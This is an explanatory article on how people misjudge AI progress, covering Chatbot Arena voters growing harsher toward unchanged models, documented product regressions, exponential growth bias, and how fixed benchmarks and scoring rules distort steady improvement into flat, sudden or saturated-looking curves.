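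People who saw the freezing record thought that climate change had affected the town more than people who saw temperatures did. Their average ratings were 7.5 and 6.6 out of 10, according to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. With records from real lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. Across the main experiments, the difference was modest but clear, at 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). The people who saw the freezing record even thought that the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures.

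A follow-up with about 400 people suggests why. When the researchers asked whether the pattern had noticeably shifted at some point, 73% of those who saw the freezing record said yes, against 56% of those who saw temperatures. Those who saw the freezing record also agreed more about when the shift happened. Frozen winters had become rarer gradually, but a run of "yes" followed by a run of "no" looks like a sudden break. Liu and colleagues call this an illusion. The freezing record made the trend more noticeable, but it also gave some people a false idea of its timing.

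Both charts showed people 80 years of history, so nobody had to remember it, and the experiment did not test whether a yes-or-no record stops a baseline from shifting. Still, a written record of frozen winters has one advantage over a sense of what is normal, because water freezes at the same temperature regardless of the previous winter. But the record shows no warming until the weather gets close to that temperature, so a lake in a much colder town could warm for decades and still freeze every year.

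## Do people judge AI systems against a moving standard?

Whether a chatbot's answer seems good enough depends partly on what the reader expects, unlike a factual question such as whether a lake froze. Users of almost every popular chatbot have complained that it got worse after its release. Sometimes they are right, because companies can change a system without changing its name. But an unchanged system will also start to disappoint people if they come to expect more, and their complaints would sound the same.

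To distinguish a change in an AI system from a change in people's standards, researchers need a system that stays the same and people who judge it repeatedly over a long period without knowing which system it is. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found all three conditions in the records of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models.

### Blind votes on unchanged models

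A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request and gets side-by-side answers from two models, which the site picks and labels only A and B. The visitor votes that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad, and the site then reveals the models' names. A vote for A or B is a *relative judgment* about which answer is better, while a vote of "both are bad" is an *absolute judgment* that neither answer is good enough.

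Many models on the site were *frozen*, meaning that they do not change. Some were dated versions that companies promise not to alter, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0314. Others were models that anyone could download in a single finished form. Chen and colleagues excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing model. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of frozen models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

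A chart of "both are bad" votes over time would be misleading, because the site kept adding better models. Suppose voters at first see only one pair of weak models and reject both answers 20% of the time. A year later they reject that pair 30% of the time, but half of all votes now concern a new, stronger pair that they reject only 10% of the time. The overall rate is still 20%, even though voters have become harsher about the original pair.

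The researchers therefore used a regression that compares each pair only with itself:

chance of a "both are bad" vote = α(pair) + β × months since May 2023

Each pair of models has its own α, a starting level that reflects how good the two models are. All pairs share the same β, the change per month. When a stronger pair joins the site, it gets its own α, so its arrival does not lower β.

The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. That is a fast rise relative to the average rejection rate of 17.1% over the whole period.

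Few pairs stayed on the site for the whole period. Most votes (92%) were cast in 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair with only about two months of votes, so the long trend comes from many short, overlapping stretches. Fourteen pairs allow a simpler check because each had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The rejection rate rose in all fourteen. Overall, it went from 15.5% to 23.3% over an average of 5.3 months, or about 1.5 percentage points a month. The regression gives 1.1 points a month for the few pairs with votes spanning at least six months. It is therefore much more certain that the rejection rate rose than exactly how fast it rose.

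### Harsher verdicts but the same ranking

In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, or about 14 points between January and mid-August. But when voters did pick a winner, they picked the stronger model about two thirds of the time throughout. The estimated trend in that share was 0.00 points a month, and the 95% confidence interval rules out a total change of more than about 2 points in either direction. If voters had become careless, the share would have fallen towards half. They could still tell better answers from worse ones as well as before, but they were satisfied less often.

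Arena voters therefore resembled the manager who gives every version of her AI assistant a 7, though the match is less close in 2023. In the first months, the stronger model's share of wins fell to as much as 9.4 points below its May level, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below. People cast few votes in those months, on a small set of early models, so the evidence for a stable ranking comes mostly from 2024.

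Individual voters also seem to have become harsher, so a change in the crowd, such as enthusiasts coming first and sceptics later, probably doesn't explain the whole trend. Among 24,508 voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, the same voter's rejection rate rose by 1.90 points a month. Among a smaller group who judged the same pair of models again more than a month later, the rate rose by 2.30 points a month, though with a much larger margin of error.

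Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. People were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers from a given pair for each month later that they cast their first recorded vote. They had no earlier recorded votes on Arena, so they probably brought this standard from elsewhere, perhaps from using other AI systems. They may also have been different kinds of people from the early voters.

Voters whose previous comparison included a stronger model were no more likely to reject the next pair. This is consistent with people judging models against a slow-moving average of many past experiences.

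Meanwhile, the models on the site were getting much better. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all comparisons in May 2023 and in 20.6% in August 2024, the highest rate of any month. In between, the rate fell to 13.8% in one month. The August figure covers only two weeks, and in the second week traffic surged and rejections jumped. Still, there was no lasting fall in rejections as the models improved.

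Helson's moving reference point would explain both results, because the average model improves as fast as the reference point rises, while a model that does not change falls further below it each month.

### Could something other than the voters have changed?

The model versions stayed the same, but people's requests, the way companies ran the models, and the website itself could have changed. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in 28 ways to test whether such changes explained the monthly rise. They found a rise every time, and it was statistically reliable in all but one analysis.

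| Votes or adjustment used | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the request's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy, single-message requests in English | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Downloadable models only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
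| Only changes that occurred between one edit of the voting page and the next | 1.03 |

Harder requests are a serious rival explanation, because people's requests do change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on earlier requests with models trained on requests from the period of the test. As the gap between the earlier requests and the test grew, an AI judge preferred the models trained on current requests more often. If something similar happened on Arena, frozen models would have given worse answers to newer requests, and voters would have been right to reject them.

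Arena's public records contain no text, so the researchers could not check whether voters became harsher about identical answers. They relied on labels that an AI model had given every request, using the same criteria for 2023 and 2024. Adjusting for these labels hardly changed the result, but the labels explain only a small part of the variation in votes. Chen and colleagues also considered hidden differences between requests, assuming these were linked to the trend as strongly as the measured ones. They calculated that hidden differences could explain the whole trend only if hidden and measured differences together accounted for about twelve times as much of the variation in votes as the measured ones alone. That seems unlikely, but the calculation rests on assumptions and is not a direct test. Among requests that many people had typed, the rise was 1.61 points a month, but there were so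 few votes that the true rise could be zero.

A company can also run a frozen model with different hidden instructions or a lower cap on answer length. Answer length stayed steady for only 8 of the 40 models checked, which suggests that either the requests or the way companies ran the models had changed. The rise for those 8 models was about a third smaller than the main estimate, although their data cover different months and opponents.

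Edits to the website seem to matter less. Programmers made 56 changes to the voting page, 11 of them substantial. The rejection rate moved by an average of 1.6 points at the substantial changes, and by the same amount at comparison dates when nothing major had changed.

No single one of these explanations explains the whole trend, but several could each account for part of it, so the true rise in people's standards may be somewhat slower than 1.71 points a month.

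### Removing the drift

If voters become harsher about all models at once, a website can measure the shift on some frozen models and subtract it from the results of others. Suppose people reject one model's pairs 6 percentage points more often in June than in January, and the other frozen pairs 5 points more often. Only the remaining 1 point could reflect a change in that model.

Chen and colleagues tried this on the 18 frozen models with the most votes over at least four months. Before the correction, 17 appeared to be getting significantly worse, with rejections rising by an average of 1.40 points a month. After the researchers subtracted the monthly shifts in pairs that did not include each model, the average rise was 0.19 points. Three models still showed a significant rise, and one showed a significant fall.

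The correction works whatever caused the drift, so it cannot show what the cause was. If everyone's requests had become harder, all the frozen models would have done worse together, and the correction would have removed that effect too.

### What a rejection means

A voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below their standard. Voters might do this more often because their standards have risen, or because they now examine answers more closely and see faults that were always there. We can't tell which from the votes. Someone who has learned to check a chatbot's references and finds that half are invented has become a better judge, and it would be odd to call their harsher verdict an error. But it would be wrong to conclude from such verdicts that the model had declined.

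The study's findings may also not apply to most users, because Arena's voters chose to spend time comparing AI models and may follow new releases more closely. The researchers identified voters by network address, but several people in an office might share an address, and one person might change addresses. They did not know which other AI systems the voters had used. The average quality of the models rose at a nearly constant rate, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that grew steadily over those months. The records end in August 2024, and standards may have risen faster or slower since then.

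Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle much of this question. Researchers would give some people strong AI systems and others weak ones, then ask both groups to rate the same saved answers. If the people who had used the strong systems gave lower ratings, new requests or changes to a website could not explain the difference.

### When the service really did get worse

In 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of the model. In the first test, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

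But every number in that test was prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study, tested both versions on 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime". Neither version was working out the answer, so each would score very well or very badly depending on how many of the numbers were prime.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 non-primes to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. The March version probably did better than in the critique because many of the new numbers had an obvious factor such as 2 or 5, and the critique had deliberately excluded such numbers. The researchers also found that when they told the model to think step by step, the March version wrote out its reasoning, while the June version gave a one-word answer. The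 cheaper GPT-3.5 improved from 50% to 76% on the same test, and GPT-4 itself got better at questions that require several facts.

The critique distinguishes a model's capability from its behaviour. GPT-4 might still have been able to do a task even if the same prompt no longer got it to do so. This change in behaviour was still a problem for users whose carefully worded prompts had stopped working. Users who said GPT-4 had changed were right, but the study did not establish that it had become less capable overall.

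At the time, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. In April 2026, however, he wrote that a new wave of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, was "grounded in real problems" (Willison, 2026).

In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company reduced how long the assistant thought by default, because long pauses made the program appear stuck. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the assistant repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, so the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it told the assistant to keep its messages short, which lowered performance by 3% on one of the company's tests. By 20 April, Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes. The underlying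 models stayed the same throughout, which shows that a product can change without a change to its model.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not easily tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Three other faults had made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, and the decline also looked like normal variation initially, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). If users' standards rise steadily, some users will always complain of decline, and a company will find it harder to identify complaints caused by a real fault.

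Other cases are mixed. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about its programming assistant, Codex. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that the Codex team had found no single large fault but several small ones, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the assistant switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also begun to connect Codex to more outside tools, and the team's tests suggested that simpler setups worked better. The investigation missed another bug that, according to Fitch in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, had reached users on 1 October and stayed in the program until January 2026, when Fitch reported its cause.

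A complaint that an AI system got worse can therefore be a hit or a false alarm. Nobody has counted how often each happens, and the published cases are a poor guide because companies are more likely to publish when they find a fault. O'Brien and Klein found that people tend to accept decline on less evidence than improvement, so a few bad answers may be enough to start a complaint. But the Claude cases show that rising standards alone are not a good reason to dismiss such complaints.

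### Philosophers who preferred the machine's answers

Blind ratings can also differ from what the same people say about AI in general. In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) followed a group of philosophy scholars and students, initially 16, from 2023 to 2025. Each year, the group wrote questions they thought would best distinguish a human philosopher from an AI system. Eleven other philosophers, all with doctorates, each answered one question, and an AI model answered every question. The group then scored the answers out of 5 without knowing who had written them.

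| Year | AI model | AI answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025, the AI answers scored higher on all six qualities the group had chosen to rate. The gap was smallest for originality, at 3.8 against 3.6. In interviews, however, the philosophers insisted that original thought was uniquely human. Their general attitude to AI in philosophy became more favourable between 2023 and 2024 but less favourable in 2025, when they scored its answers highest.

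The interviewees' objections had changed too. In 2023, one professor dismissed ChatGPT as a sophisticated parrot. By 2025, they readily accepted that AI could build a sound argument, but questioned whether it understood anything. One said that a real philosopher would challenge the assumptions behind a question, while AI always worked within them.

This could be a moving standard, with people asking for understanding once AI had mastered argument. It could also be a consistent position, since someone can think a text is original and still believe that its author did not think. The scores measured the texts, whereas the interviews also covered what produced them. Meng and colleagues suggest that the expert-designed scoring scheme may have left out some of what philosophers value. They could have learned more by telling the group which answers came from AI and then interviewing them again.

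The numbers are also weak evidence because the group was small, some people dropped out, and the paper reports no statistical tests, noting that the analysis was still under way. The AI model changed every year, so the study does not test how people judge a frozen one. The same eleven philosophers gave the human answers each year, and the scores for those answers rose, so there is no sign that these raters became harsher, as the Arena voters did.

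### The AI effect

The philosophers' shift from argument to understanding resembles an old pattern called the *AI effect*, in which people allegedly stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer argues that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. According to Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025), the same article notes that GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people in conversation that it is human, and that this "barely made the news". People may have paid little attention because they had raised their standard for intelligence, or because they had decided long before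 that the test was a poor one.

In *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence*, Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson (2024) found that Americans were reluctant to describe familiar technology, such as navigation apps, as AI. These people may have stopped thinking of navigation apps as AI, or they may never have thought of them that way. A poll taken at a single time can't show which, so it can't settle whether their standard has moved.

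In *The AI Effect* (2023), Santoro and Monin tested a related question, whether reading about advances in AI changes which traits people consider essential to being human. About 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable abilities of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 traits is to being human. Ten of the traits were ones people share with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten were distinctively human, such as having a personality or feeling love. People who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential than people who had read about trees did.

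*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) also predicted that people would see the traits humans share with AI as less essential to being human, but they did not. Logic seemed just as essential to people who had read about AI as to those who had not. This counts against the simplest version of the charge, in which people devalue whatever a machine has just learned to do. The evidence is indirect, though, because participants judged what makes someone human, not what counts as intelligent.

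Defenders of changing standards reply that some of the old tests were bad. Many people once assumed that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess well. Engineers then built programs that played superbly and could do nothing else, which was a good reason to stop using chess as a test. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes this alternative, in which people revise their tests because they understand intelligence better.

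Both sides can be right about different tests, so it helps to check whether anyone defined what a test was meant to measure before a machine passed it. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and created a set of visual puzzles called ARC to measure it. The best models of the time solved about 5% of them. OpenAI's o3 solved about 80% in late 2024, and a harder version followed in early 2025. Leading models approached human level on the second version in about a year, and a third, interactive version appeared in March 2026. In *Summits and Goalposts*, gus1365199 argues that a new version of the test does not by itself move the goalposts. That seems fair as long as Chollet's definition stays the same. But two leading models scored below 0.5% on the third version soon after its release, and someone who saw only that result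 could easily miss how much AI had improved on the first two.

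## Why can steady progress look flat, then sudden, then finished?

In September 2026, about six months after the third version of ARC was released, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it under standard conditions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). The rise from under 1% in half a year may have been a sudden leap, but steady improvement can look much the same, because people tend to underestimate compounding growth and a test with fixed questions understates progress near the bottom and top of its scale.

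### Projecting growth that compounds

In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people numbers from a series that grew exponentially, multiplying by the same factor at every step, and asked them to estimate a later number. Nine in ten guessed less than half the correct number, and two thirds guessed less than a tenth of it, according to Teichman and Zamir (2022). Psychologists call this underestimation *exponential growth bias*.

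Wagenaar and Timmers explain in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that participants in the earlier experiments multiplied by a constant factor rather than extending a straight line, but the factor was far too small. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before. A typical participant would continue it as if the factor were about 1.2. After four more steps, the true series has grown 55-fold and the projection only about twofold.

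Students in a study by Wagenaar and Timmers underestimated growth more when they saw more numbers from the same series. The study gave 128 psychology students series that covered the same growth in three, five or seven numbers, such as 3, 20, 148 or 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148. The correct answer for this growth was about 8,100, but the study's fitted equations imply typical answers of about 780 from three numbers, 440 from five and 320 from seven. A few widely spaced numbers seemed to give students a general feeling that the answer would be large, without making them more sensitive to the growth itself. AI companies now release models every few weeks, so someone who follows every release might expect less growth than someone who checks once a year. This is speculative, because the evidence comes from number puzzles that students had 20 seconds each to solve.

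People seem to struggle with compounding, not with extending trends generally. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people with scatterplots and found that they extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) summarises METR's finding that the horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled every seven months since 2019. Suppose the best model today can complete one-hour tasks and the best model seven months ago could complete half-hour tasks. One forecaster expects the doubling to continue. Another, like the planner who added two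 hours a year, expects the horizon to grow by half an hour every seven months.

| Time from now | Doubling every seven months | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 year | 3.3 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 years | 10.8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 3 years | 35.3 hours | 3.6 hours |

At one doubling every seven months, a quantity doubles about 5.14 times in three years, which makes it about 35 times larger. If the doubling continues, the straight line is too low by a factor of ten after three years.

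A forecaster who redraws the line every year from the latest figures, still assuming that the last seven months' gain will repeat, will each time predict about 57% of the true figure for the following year. Forecasters whose errors keep falling on the same side should suspect that they have assumed the wrong shape for the curve.

### What reduces the bias

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) asked Americans in March 2020 to guess the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. People underestimated the growth by an average of 45.7%, even though it had already happened. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Someone who made the same mistake about AI would think that the chatbots of 2022 were better than they were and that today's are worse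 than they are.

In a second study, some participants first read three sentences warning that people forget how the spread speeds up and stating that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses were closer to the true curve than other participants' guesses, but still too low.

The researchers then gave people the current number of cases and the doubling time, and asked them to estimate the number 15 days ahead. People who first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than people who guessed in one go. Working year by year had not helped in the older experiments that Wagenaar and Timmers describe, perhaps because those participants had to work out the growth rate from the numbers, whereas Lammers and colleagues supplied it and matched the steps to it. Small steps may help people apply a growth rate they know, but not work one out.

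Stating growth as a doubling time also helps. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, people estimated how many cases an outbreak would cause in 30 days. When the researchers described the growth as 26% a day, 90% of people showed the bias, and the median answer was 15,000, when the true figure was about 999,000. When they described almost the same growth as a doubling every three days, 67% showed the bias, and the median answer was 256,000, still about a quarter of the true figure.

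Logarithmic charts can also help. Each step up the side of a logarithmic chart multiplies the value by the same number, rather than adding the same amount as on an ordinary chart, so growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of several imaginary epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. With logarithmic charts, people came close to the right answer for the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31% a day. For the faster epidemics, the worst estimates came from ordinary charts whose vertical axis ran to 10,000 cases when the epidemic had not yet reached 1,000. On that axis, early growth looks like a flat line along the bottom. A chart that compares early AI systems with expert human performance could mislead people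 in the same way.

Logarithmic charts cause errors of their own. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people misread the small marks on the logarithmic axis and had trouble describing the data. They overestimated future growth with logarithmic charts and underestimated it with ordinary ones.

### How a fixed test distorts steady progress

A forecaster who never makes these mistakes can still misread AI progress from test scores. Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a system gets right, which can't go below 0 or above 100. A standard formula from educational testing relates that percentage to ability:

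score = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose an AI system's ability and a test's difficulty are measured on the same scale, and the system scores 50% when the two are equal. Its ability starts four units below the test's difficulty and rises by one unit every year.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | |
| 1 | −3 | 5% | 3 points |
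| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 5 | +1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 6 | +2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 7 | +3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 8 | +4 | 98% | 3 points |

The system improves by the same amount every year, but its score barely moves at first, then rises quickly, then barely moves again. The ratio of right answers to wrong ones (the odds) multiplies by about 2.7 every year. In the last year the score rises by only 3 points, but the share of wrong answers falls by more than 60%.

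A contest against a fixed opponent behaves the same way. Chess ratings use a version of this formula, in which a player should score about 9% against an opponent rated 400 points higher and about 91% against one rated 400 points lower. If a chess program starts 800 points below a grandmaster whose rating stays the same, and gains 50 points a year, its expected score rises only from about 1% to 9% in the first eight years. The grandmaster could easily conclude that the program is not improving. Over the next sixteen years, its expected score rises from about 9% to 91%.

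The same curve connects test scores to METR's time horizon. In METR's formula, a model's chance of completing a task depends on the difference between the logarithms of the model's horizon and the task's length. If the curve is as steep as the one in the table, the chance simplifies to horizon/(horizon + task length). A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete an eight-hour task 1/9 of the time, or 11%. With each doubling of the horizon, the success rate would rise to 20%, then 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%. The same progress therefore appears as exponential growth in the horizon and as an S-curve in the success rate.

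Most real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which makes scores rise more gradually. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone scores about 25%.

### Benchmark histories

ImageNet was a yearly contest in which programs had five guesses at the main object in a photograph. The winner's error rate was about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet cut it to about 15%. The winning error rate was below 4% by 2015 and about 2% in 2017, when the contest ended. The S-curve predicts the flat finish but does not explain the jump in 2012. That jump really was sudden, because it came from a new method. In the table's ability units, it was about five times the gain of the year before.

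MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from law to physics. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in 2020, most models scored close to the 25% that guessing would give, and the largest version of GPT-3 scored 44%. GPT-4 scored 86% in March 2023. By the end of 2024, leading models from several companies scored around 90%. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that more than 6% of the questions contained errors, so these models had less room to improve than their scores suggest.

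Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, approached the maximum much faster. The best score was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro then solved 6 of the 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 97.6%. That month the model solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

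The last score comes from a revised version of the test, which OpenAI labels "v2", so it is not fully comparable with the others. In ability units, which correct for the S-curve, the three gains are about 1.0, 1.4 and 4.2. The curve therefore makes the rise look more abrupt than it was, but the last gain is still the largest. That gain could reflect faster progress, the revised questions, or both.

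Access to the questions could also inflate scores. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had 28 of the original 48 problems, with their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of those 28 and 11 of the 20 that Epoch had kept back, so there is no sign that access inflated its score.

GPT-6 Astra's score on the third version of ARC depended on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. The organisation that runs ARC recorded 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a special adapter, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI highlighted the higher figure and described the benchmark as saturated, but a better model could still score much higher with the standard harness.

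The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The 20-point gap looks so large partly because these scores are in the steep part of the curve. It amounts to about one unit of ability, the same as the difference between 95% and 98% near the top of a test.

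### When is a benchmark full?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 widely used text benchmarks. It calls a benchmark *saturated* when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are that close but not near the ceiling, it calls the benchmark *stagnated*, because a new kind of model might still pull ahead.

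To measure saturation, the researchers compare the gap between the best score and the fifth-best with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (best score − fifth-best score)/standard error of the gap

saturation index = e^(−R²)

If the top five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the uncertainty, the index falls towards 0. The researchers treat 0.7 or more as high saturation. They replace the number of questions with its square root when calculating the standard error, so that a few very large tests do not dominate the results.

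Suppose the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best 90%. On a test with 400 questions the index is 0.80, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. On a test with 10,000 questions it is only 0.34, because a 4-point gap is less likely to be noise. But for a test of either length, the index would be the same if the best model scored 10% and the fifth-best 6%. The index measures how tightly the top models cluster, not how close they are to the ceiling, so it can be high at either the flat start or the flat end of the S-curve. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low, and warn against concluding in such cases that AI has mastered the task.

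The index was 0.7 or more for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 43% of those released in the past two years and 55% of those more than five years old. This trend with age was not statistically reliable by itself, but when the researchers analysed many properties together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation. The link with the number of questions comes partly from how the index is calculated, because a longer test has a smaller standard error.

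Some common precautions seemed to make little difference. Benchmarks with secret questions were about as saturated as public ones, though there were only four secret benchmarks, too few to conclude much. Benchmarks that required written answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts, however, were less saturated than others of similar age.

The figure of 29 also depends on the researchers' choices. When they changed how strongly the number of questions affected the standard error, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but about four fifths moved to a different saturation category, usually a neighbouring one.

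### A full test or stalled progress?

If the best score on a benchmark stays at 98% for a year, AI may have stopped improving at that kind of task, or it may have improved a great deal but had little room to score higher. Researchers would need a harder test to tell which.

Tier 4 had a successor almost immediately. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model scores by proving or disproving a conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and four other models scored 0%. Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4, which is also a test of research-level mathematics. Depending on which of its two scores they saw, someone might think that AI had hardly started in mathematics or that it had little left to learn.

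Replacing a test once models score near the maximum can itself hide progress, because scores on the harder test start in the flat part of the curve, where large improvements barely raise the score. If every test is replaced this way, the newest score will often be low, however capable the models become. Epoch's combined index avoids some of this problem. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in September 2026 the index still separated three leading models, with scores of 166, 164 and 162.

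A plateau well below 100% is harder to interpret. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software problems, using automatic tests to check their solutions. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, for many of the tasks that models often failed, these tests rejected solutions that worked. The effective ceiling was therefore below 100%, and models could be near the ceiling of a benchmark with such faults even when their scores seem to leave room for improvement. But a plateau can also mean that progress has stalled, so a claim of hidden progress needs evidence from another test.

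### Were "emergent" abilities an artefact of scoring?

Researchers have argued about a similar problem in comparisons of small and large models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues described tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability *emergent* if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

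Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns a point only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right 0.6% of the time. At 80% per digit it gets 11% of answers right, at 90% it gets 35%, and at 99% it gets 90%. Accuracy on each digit improves gradually, but the score stays near zero and then rises steeply.

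When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, GPT-3's sudden gains became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also created apparent emergence in image-recognition models by choosing a harsh enough rule.

Defenders of emergence answered that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, and so is a program with a small error that stops it from running. Gradual improvement in a model can therefore suddenly improve what people can do with it, much as Willison described when two slightly better models crossed his "invisible capability line".

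In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found jumps that remained even under smooth scoring rules, which give partial credit. They compared models by their error in predicting text. On some tasks, models performed at chance until that error fell below a certain level, and then began to improve. Scoring explains many of the early examples, but probably not all. Anyone who sees a sudden jump can check whether the model was getting closer to the right answer beforehand.

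### A temporary surge or a lasting exponential?

The S-curves so far have come from the way people measure AI, but Ge and colleagues argue that capability itself may follow one. METR chose time horizon partly because, unlike a percentage, it has no upper limit and so can show whether growth is exponential. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint, after which growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. METR had also considered an S-curve, but with a midpoint far in the future.

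The early part of an S-curve is very hard to tell from an exponential. With the formula from the table, the S-curve is only 5% below a matching exponential three units before the midpoint, about 27% below it one unit before, and 50% below it at the midpoint. The first few years of data would therefore look exponential in either case.

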